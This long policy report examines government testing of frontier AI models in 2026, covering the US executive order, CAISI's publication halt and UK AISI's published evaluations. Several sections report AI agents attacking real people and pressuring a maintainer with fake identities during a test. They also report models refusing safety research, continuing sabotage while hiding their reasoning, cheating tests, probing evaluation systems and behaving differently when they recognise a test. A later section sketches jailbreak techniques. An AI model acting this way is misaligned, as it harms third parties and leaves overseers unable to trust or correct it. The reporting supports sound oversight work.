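President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending government computers and infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 covers testing, and its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

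The section gave two tasks to the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three departments had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but Commerce was not in charge. The order does not mention CAISI.

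The departments first had to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but Section 3 makes no provision for sharing them with the public.

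The second task was to design a voluntary framework that would let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to requirements on use and nondisclosure. The section may not be read as creating a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

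The nondisclosure wording applies to the government's access to the model, so it is probably meant to stop officials from leaking a company's secrets. Whether it also covers test results depends on the framework, which the government has not published. The classified process concerns only hacking. Section 3 does not classify tests of a model's knowledge of biology or of how well its safeguards hold.

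The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which can come well before the public release. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations. Under the framework, a test of such a model could end long before most people could use it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the scheme will miss risks if developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. It also noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for public transparency about testing. Halting publication would therefore not break any promise CAISI had made in those agreements.

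### The halt

The order does not forbid CAISI to publish, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that CAISI had received a separate instruction not to. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

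The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction.

The reason given makes some sense for a temporary pause. If the NSA was about to classify its measurements of hacking ability, officials might not have wanted CAISI to publish similar figures in the meantime. But the order's deadline for the new process was 1 August, and four months later there was still no report on an American model, so the pause was beginning to look like a lasting policy.

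The Journal also reported that the instruction came amid growing worry that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That worry was real, but it is a weak reason to withhold every report, because a benchmark score is of little use to an attacker. CAISI published Mythos Preview's score for writing attacks less than six weeks later, apparently without objection.

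Rivalry between agencies may have played a part. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Section 3 supports their complaint, at least on hacking, because it puts the NSA's director in charge of judgements that CAISI had been well placed to make. Cairncross, who helped silence CAISI, is one of the people the director must consult. This doesn't prove a motive, but rivalry explains the facts at least as well as the fear of misuse does.

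The halt in June also changed less than the headlines implied, because CAISI had already gone almost 18 months without publishing a report on an American model. The public mainly lost the prospect that CAISI would publish another.

### Why reports on Chinese models kept coming

CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. It published its Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July and its GLM-5.3 assessment in September. CAISI thus published three reports in 100 days, as many as in the 17 months before the halt.

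The developers released all three models after 9 June, so the reports were not left over from before the pause. Britain's involvement might explain why the Kimi K3 assessment was published. UK AISI also published the joint assessment on its own site, and no American official could have stopped it from publishing its own results. But CAISI published the two GLM reports alone, so British involvement doesn't explain those.

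The most likely explanation is that the pause applied only to models that American developers submit for testing, or that officials soon narrowed it to those. The Chinese models were already public and came with no confidentiality agreement, and much of the testing used public benchmarks, so publishing the results revealed little about the classified process that the NSA was setting up. The pause may instead have covered everything, with officials making exceptions for reports they liked. Both explanations fit what has been published so far, and no public statement from either government seems to show which is correct.

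### A body without a permanent director

CAISI's leadership was unstable throughout this period. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. A replacement, evidently Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director on 5 May, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

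The turnover probably did not cause the halt, because Fall seems to have still been in charge when the instruction came. But it may have made the halt harder to reverse, because an acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time, and perhaps less standing, to push for publication.

According to the Associated Press, critics of CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House fear that officials there could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right, since a better-funded body with closer ties to the White House might run more tests but publish fewer of the results. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his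 science advisers.

According to the same story, the body "has stopped publishing its research", and members of Congress began asking why in August. The body has published three reports on Chinese models since June, so the claim is too broad for that whole period. It may refer only to reports on American models, or it may mean that all publication had stopped by November. A gap since September would be weak evidence of a halt, because nearly five months passed between the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, when no halt was in force.

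By early December, NIST's list also had two documents under the new name, CAISSI. One gives practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The other is a draft on measuring uplift, open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Neither evaluates a particular model, and the latest model evaluation on the list is still the report on GLM-5.3.

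## What have the UK and other governments published?

Britain still reports on American models by name, while the US government last did so in December 2024. UK AISI published nothing about named models for 11 months after the joint reports of late 2024, but in 2026 it issued at least ten posts with results for named models. Half of these cover hacking ability, and most of the others cover models acting outside their instructions. None appeared before the developer had announced the model. Other governments have published very little about particular models.

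### Early results without names

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024 but did not name the models. Its *Fourth progress report* describes tests that April of publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards. Even basic "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's refusals, worked on the models.

UK AISI didn't need the developers' permission to test these models, so it is not obvious why it withheld the names. It may have wanted to stay on good terms with companies it was asking for access to unreleased models.

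The progress report also said that UK AISI had tested one frontier model before release, again without naming it. The institute promised to share more about such tests in due course. Six months later, it published the first of the two joint reports.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025, UK AISI published a report that pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that UK AISI tests systems both before and after release, so the report presumably pools both kinds of test. The institute wrote that it wanted to show broad trends, not compare specific models or developers.

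Some of the findings are striking:

- In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.
- People without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).
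- UK AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. But for some kinds of harmful request, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to defeat as another released six months earlier.

The virus result shows how much a summary can leave out. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the share of people who succeed. If 5% of the internet group succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher mean that about 20% of the AI group did. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, about 54% of the AI group did. A reader who has only the ratio can't tell whether most of the AI group succeeded. The finding also refers only to "frontier models", so a legislator can't tell from it which company to question.

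Many of the charts have a similar limit because the line at each date shows only the highest score among all models released by then. If three models come out in turn and score 30%, 50% and 45%, the line rises to 50% and stays there. It doesn't show the third model's score, even if that model has the most users. A reader might guess from the date of a rise which model caused it, but not if several companies released models that month.

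The 40-fold safeguard figure is even harder to interpret because it compares just two models, and UK AISI itself cautioned that safeguards vary from model to model. If the two came from different developers, the gap might only mean that one company took more care than the other. In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government described the figure as an improvement between model generations, which suggests general progress.

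Pooling does let the institute publish on subjects where it is reluctant to name models. It withheld its biology findings from both joint reports, but the Trends Report disclosed that people with PhDs scored 38% on the institute's biology questions and that the best models exceeded them by up to 60%. This appears to be a relative difference, which would put the best model's score at about 61%. Someone planning an attack would learn from these results that AI can help, but neither they nor a customer or member of Parliament would learn which product helps most.

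A pooled report can also go out of date while newer estimates remain unpublished. The Trends Report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and it described this figure as an upper bound. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months, but it did not disclose this until May. Over a year, task length would grow about 2.8-fold at the eight-month rate and about 5.9-fold at the 4.7-month rate.

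### The reports on named models

UK AISI's list of posts has no report devoted to named models between the o1 report of 18 December 2024 and 26 November 2025. In those 11 months the institute wrote mainly about test methods, software tools and its research plans. It then published the following:

| Published | Models | Timing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Tested Opus 4.5 before release | Sabotage of safety research |
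| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Published after the announcement of 7 April | Hacking |
| 27 April 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Tested the first two before release | Sabotage of safety research |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Published after release | Hacking |
| May 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Published a month after the first version's launch | Hacking |
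| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested after release | Hacking |
| 23 July 2026, with CAISI | Kimi K3 | Tested after launch | Hacking |
| 4 August 2026 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested with some safeguards off | Incident during a test |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Published 25 days after the system card | Unauthorised attacks in simulations |
| 23 October 2026 | Mythos 5 | Tested after the incident | Causes of the incident |
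| 2 December 2026 | Models including Mythos 5.2 | Tested Mythos 5.2 before release | How easy models are to monitor |

Other posts may name models in their full papers, so the table is a minimum.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a good example of the new form. It is a short web page with a few charts, published within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. It reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network that the institute later gave to Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

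The page states several limits. Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulation built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment. The simulated networks had no defenders, as in the later test of Kimi K3. The institute expected the model to score higher in longer runs, because it was still making progress when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

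The page gives outsiders less to check than the joint reports did. It does not state the number of expert challenges, so they can't calculate a standard error for the 73%. The standard error could be as much as 10 percentage points with 20 challenges, but no more than about 4 with 100. The page also omits task-by-task results, the kind of detail that let readers find the mistakes in the 2024 reports.

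A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to its results, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. The increase from three successes in ten to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

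UK AISI also reported on GPT-5.5 and found its hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. That made the finding more urgent for companies defending their networks, and they could not have learned it from a pooled report that left out the model's name.

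### What naming the models adds

The sabotage tests are the clearest example of results that pooling would have hidden. In each scenario, the model acted as a research assistant at an AI company, working on the safety of future models. The staff looked for attempts to undermine that work.

In the first round, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reported no sabotage by any of three Claude models. But it found that Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do certain safety research. Customers who wanted a model for that kind of work could use this finding.

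The second round had 297 scenarios and a new kind of test. The staff gave each model the record of a sabotage attempt that was already under way, as if the model had begun it, and watched whether it carried on. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* gives these rates for actively continuing:

- Mythos Preview: 7%
- Sonnet 4.6: 4%
- Opus 4.6: 3%
- Opus 4.7: 0%

No model started sabotage unprompted. When Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt and its history included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5% to 8%, and the institute did not know why.

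All four models came from one company, and two of them were new that month, but they behaved so differently that an average of about 3.5% would misrepresent both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The test is also artificial, since a model in real use may never inherit someone else's sabotage. When staff asked the models to tell the test scenarios from real work, they could, so they may have behaved better in the test than they would elsewhere. The institute advised caution for that reason.

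### Sparser, or different?

UK disclosure changed form and then grew. The institute's list has 23 posts from 2024, 33 from 2025 and 41 from 2026 up to 26 October, but these totals include staff news and partnerships. The number of posts with results for named models is a better measure of how much testing was disclosed. There were two in 2024, one in 2025 and at least ten in 2026, all ten from April onwards.

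The UK's record in 2025 alone could reasonably have suggested that it was pulling back from publishing test results. By December of that year, the institute had studied more than 30 systems and issued model-specific reports on five (the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), or at most 17%. This count excludes models that appeared only as comparisons or in research papers.

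Growth since then has been uneven. Judging by the titles and summaries on the list, no post gives the chemistry or biology results of a named frontier model. The October 2026 biology posts cover specialised biological models and whether coding agents can rebuild such models. All the American models in the table come from Anthropic or OpenAI, although UK AISI has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Google's absence from the table doesn't indicate whether its models did well or badly in UK AISI's tests.

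Test results can also come out too late for some customers to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. In a post on 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Customers who chose the model in its first three weeks did not have that finding. The institute described the evaluation as new, so it may not have had the result at launch.

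### The incident in the institute's own tests

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The team found that AI agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour and published an account a week later.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives unusually specific details about one hacking challenge, which staff had run 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took actions outside the test, 19 in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

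As a rough comparison, the published counts show that Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. The 21% probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. The web version of the report names only the two models that misbehaved.

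UK AISI also disclosed its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The institute admitted it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed.

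UK AISI disclosed the incidents within a week, even though they embarrassed both the institute and two companies whose cooperation it depends on. The story might have come out anyway, because some of the agent's activity was already visible on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the institute had to notify GitHub and the people affected. But nothing obliged UK AISI to list its own errors in such detail or to count the incidents by model.

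A week before the alert, the AI Security Institute had already published findings on models that cheat in its tests. In one case, a model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from outside, after staff had accidentally set it an impossible task.

The report correctly stressed that the test conditions did not match how the public gets these models, though a few customers have access closer to those conditions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the safety filters it builds into Fable 5, the version on general sale. iTnews also reports that UK AISI had by then searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

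On 1 October the institute published more about the incident, describing changes to its security. On 23 October it released an investigation of why the model had acted as it did (UK AISI, 2026). For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

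Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. It gives the same count of nine runs out of 43. Readers can therefore compare the tester's account with the developer's, which they can rarely do for a government test.

### Anthropic withholds a model

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Kelly (2026) also called it a first in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

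The company gave a brief public explanation in its announcement, which said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September Anthropic also promised to give "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. The institute was evidently METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic was therefore not refusing outside scrutiny in general.

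A fuller explanation emerged two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico and Bloomberg, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly helped halt CAISI's publications in June. A senior official told Politico that the White House made the request because the companies are American and because the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

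Anthropic may therefore have had little choice. The US government had already blocked it once that year from releasing its newest models to foreign nationals, so it had good reason to comply with a request. The press usually says Anthropic "declined to submit", which probably overstates how independent the decision was.

The official also told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British minister's statement in June that UK AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release. Both could be true if the Americans tested those models first and UK AISI still received them before the launch. Accounts of the events in September also differ on how many models Anthropic held back. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals within a month, while Stan's account identifies only Mythos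 5.1.

The dispute also mattered for publication. CAISI was no longer reporting on American models, so UK AISI was the only government body still publishing such reports, and the public would lose them if it lost early access. UK AISI could test models after release, but this would be difficult for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations could use. The rules for the American checks were also secret. Semafor reported that groups from both left and right had asked the administration to release its AI security framework.

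Access resumed within weeks. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would continue to test the most powerful models before release, and that the British government had worked with the US government to secure this. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg interview in which Narayan said he was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but warned that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

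There is now evidence that the arrangement works. On 2 December, UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report, drawing on its pre-deployment tests. The paper includes results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld. UK AISI found that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. It is unclear whether the institute ever tested Mythos 5.1.

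### Other governments

Several countries' institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which publishes mostly on how to test. In a joint exercise that UK AISI wrote up in July 2025, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. The fraud and leakage part used two models as agents in nine languages and examined how well models can judge an agent's behaviour. The participants wanted to learn about the problems of testing agents and treated the models' scores as secondary. The network's posts from February and July 2026 also cover good practice and open questions in evaluation.

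If this work leads institutes to agree on how many attempts to allow or how to grade an answer, outsiders can compare their results more easily. But the work does not help anyone decide whether to trust a particular model.

No government body in the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada or Australia appears to have published anything comparable to the British report on Mythos Preview. Those bodies may have had less to publish. UK AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg, and few others are likely to have had similar access to models before release.

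Some of these governments may learn more about test results than their citizens do. UK AISI agreed with Australia's institute in May 2026 to share research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June. If governments share unpublished test results through such partnerships, Australian officials could learn of a finding about an American model before the model's users do.

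## What do the developers reveal about government tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed more about government tests of their models than the US government has, and sometimes more than the British government. They have reported some serious weaknesses they had not fully fixed. But each company decides what to include and how to word it, and CAISI has published no reports on American models that readers could compare with the companies' accounts.

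### How a finding reaches a system card

The testers' findings normally arrive shortly before release, when the developer's staff are also writing the system card. The developer's agreement with the testers may limit what the card can include. If the government publishes nothing, the card may be the only public record of the test.

Early cards had very little on government tests. Anthropic's card for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, disclosed that UK AISI had tested a near-final version and shared its results with US AISI. A critical forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that UK AISI had received only "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. The inference was reasonable but rested entirely on what the card left out. OpenAI (2024) named both institutes in its card for o1 and noted that their evaluations were "not included in this report".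 The omission did little harm at the time, because the institutes published their own report 13 days later.

More recent cards do include results, in the developer's words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) labels its passage on METR, the non-profit evaluator, as OpenAI's own summary and links to METR's full report. METR did not consider its main measurement reliable, because the model cheated unusually often. OpenAI added that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. Readers can check that favorable interpretation against METR's report. OpenAI provides no such link in the card's four sections on UK AISI, and doesn't state whether the institute approved the text. The institute probably had some influence on the text, since one sentence warns that UK AISI expects further testing to find similar weaknesses, which a company would be unlikely to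 volunteer.

The GPT-5.6 card opens with the six points OpenAI considers most important, and its introduction calls the model's safeguards "our most robust yet". The card reports on page 77 of 80 that UK AISI defeated those safeguards. The result may be there only because OpenAI organises its cards by topic, but anyone who read just the introduction would miss it.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google faced a public dispute in 2025 over how little it had disclosed about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released on 25 March and called experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller report on 28 April, but did not name a government tester in either.

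In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge Google made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google told TIME that it was honouring the pledge and that UK AISI and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5. It also said that UK AISI had received the model only after its release in March.

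The parliamentarians had a good case that Google had been slow and vague, but it is harder to show that Google broke the pledge. The signatories had promised to explain how governments were involved in assessing their models, "if at all", but had set no deadline and had allowed themselves exceptions for sensitive commercial information. Still, the pledge was of little use to the public if people learned about government testing five months after release, and only because a journalist asked. They also learned nothing about what UK AISI had found.

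Google was more open about access in November 2025, when it announced Gemini 3 and named UK AISI among the bodies that had received early access. It did not give the institute's findings. Little information is available from the American side about tests of models from Google or xAI, the developer of Grok. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

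### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in September 2025

On 12 September 2025, two weeks after the Gemini story, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with the two institutes.

The most specific finding in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is about ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws in it that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but seems to have found the flaws after release, so a pre-deployment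 test alone might have missed them.

UK AISI worked on a different problem, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, its staff repeatedly attacked prototypes as OpenAI strengthened them. They submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. By the end, finding a general-purpose attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start.

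Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government tests of the filters that catch attempts to get round Claude's refusals. The testers could get past early versions with false statements, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection of others, and one attack led it to redesign the safeguards. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak attack into one that worked across many requests, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences.

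Anthropic's post gives no success rates and rarely shows which institute found what. It is also vague about which weaknesses were in products on sale and which were only in prototypes. OpenAI's post is clearer on all of these points. Neither post would help an attacker much, which suggests that a tester can disclose the kind of flaw it found, and whether the developer fixed it, without publishing the attack.

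NIST (2025) then credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' two posts for details. UK AISI did the same. The companies being tested had therefore written the main public account of what CAISI found in American products that year.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, has results from both institutes, but in very different amounts of detail.

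CAISI tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no "broad increase" in ability compared with a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. That doesn't rule out a narrow increase, and the system card doesn't state how capable the GPT-5 version was. CAISI also found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on two kinds of hacking test, but its specialists saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model themselves. The card gives no scores for any of these tests. CAISI published its ExploitBench score for GPT-5.5 almost three months later, in its report on a Chinese model.

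The British results include numbers. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges in at least one of five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8 points. These figures match 19 and 15 successes in 21 challenges, with 95% confidence intervals, so readers can estimate the test's size. They could not do that from UK AISI's own page on Mythos Preview that month.

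UK AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. Experts took six hours to develop it, and it worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards but gave UK AISI a wrongly configured version, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI did have some evidence from outside testers, who had also attacked the safeguards. The final version blocked every serious attack they had confirmed, but OpenAI ran and described those testing campaigns itself. The criticism is fair on its main point, that no independent body had confirmed the repair.

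The next card made the doubts look more reasonable. For GPT-5.6, in July, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks such as developing an attack. By contrast, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for an automated search. The best universal jailbreak from that search worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before OpenAI blocked it. A criminal would probably need longer than UK AISI, which had advantages that criminals lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations.

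OpenAI wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the reported jailbreaks by launch, which is a weaker claim than having fixed them all. It did not state in the card that UK AISI had confirmed the fixes. By contrast, OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all the findings from the private companies that tested the same safeguards.

The card also gives UK AISI's hacking scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. It solved 95% of the expert challenges and completed the simulated company attack "The Last Ones" in seven of ten attempts, compared with 85% and two of ten for GPT-5.5. In the April card, GPT-5.5 had completed the attack once in ten attempts and scored 90.5% on the expert challenges with five attempts or 66.7% with one, neither of which matches the new 85%. OpenAI warns in general that comparison figures may vary slightly between cards, but it doesn't state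 how many attempts the 85% allowed. The improvement on the simulated attack is still large enough to be fairly convincing, but the improvement on the expert challenges isn't.

The table compares these disclosures with the earlier ones.

| Disclosure | Testing body named | Result | Numbers | Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 card, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | No | No | No | No |
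| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, April 2025 | None | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI post, September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Yes | A few | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic post, September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with one still in progress |
| GPT-5.5 card, April 2026 | CAISI | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 card, April 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but UK AISI could not verify it |
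| GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, with more jailbreaks expected |

### Where are CAISI's findings?

Transformer reported that the summer's system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic listed vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is correct for GPT-5.6. Four sections of its card cover UK AISI's work, and none covers CAISI's.

The two institutes may have been doing different work. According to the GPT-5.5 card, CAISI tested the model's capabilities, and only UK AISI attacked its safeguards. UK AISI also has far more staff, and repeated rounds of attack take a lot of time. But CAISI can find vulnerabilities too, as it did with ChatGPT Agent. A division of labour also doesn't explain why the GPT-5.6 card lacks even the brief paragraphs on CAISI's capability tests that OpenAI included in April.

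The halt on CAISI's publications came between those two cards. Officials may have wanted the companies to keep CAISI's findings private too, or OpenAI may have left them out to avoid annoying an administration that had delayed the model's release. The government's new classified process could explain the missing hacking results, but not the missing biology results. The halt fits the timing best as an explanation, but the case for it relies on a change between only two cards, and no public evidence shows that anyone told OpenAI to leave CAISI out.

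Timing may be the better explanation for Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Mythos and Fable only days before the models went offline in June. If that was after their launch, the results came too late for the original card. Another possibility is that CAISI found no vulnerabilities, though that would be surprising given that UK AISI found several.

### How far the companies' accounts can be trusted

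A developer has good reasons to report a flaw it has repaired. Doing so shows that it invited scrutiny, acted on it and improved the product for customers. Reporting an unrepaired flaw is embarrassing and may help attackers. Capability results can also serve as advertising, since many customers want a model that is good at security work. We would therefore expect the cards to overrepresent repaired flaws and impressive scores.

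The September 2025 posts fit that expectation, but the two OpenAI cards fit it less well. OpenAI disclosed a repair that UK AISI could not verify, and then a series of jailbreaks that the institute expected to continue. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples from UK AISI's hacking tests. The model continued sabotage that was already under way about 1% of the time, and when it did, it usually hid this from the user.

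The companies sometimes publish before the government or provide details that it does not. OpenAI's July card mentions that GPT-5.6, when given an impossible task, ran code on an outside service and triggered a security alert at UK AISI. The institute apparently described the same episode later that month. UK AISI's list of posts has no separate report on its pre-release hacking tests of GPT-5.6 or on Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic included the institute's tests of simulated network attacks in the Opus 5 card. On biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Neither government has published such a direct judgement about a named American model.

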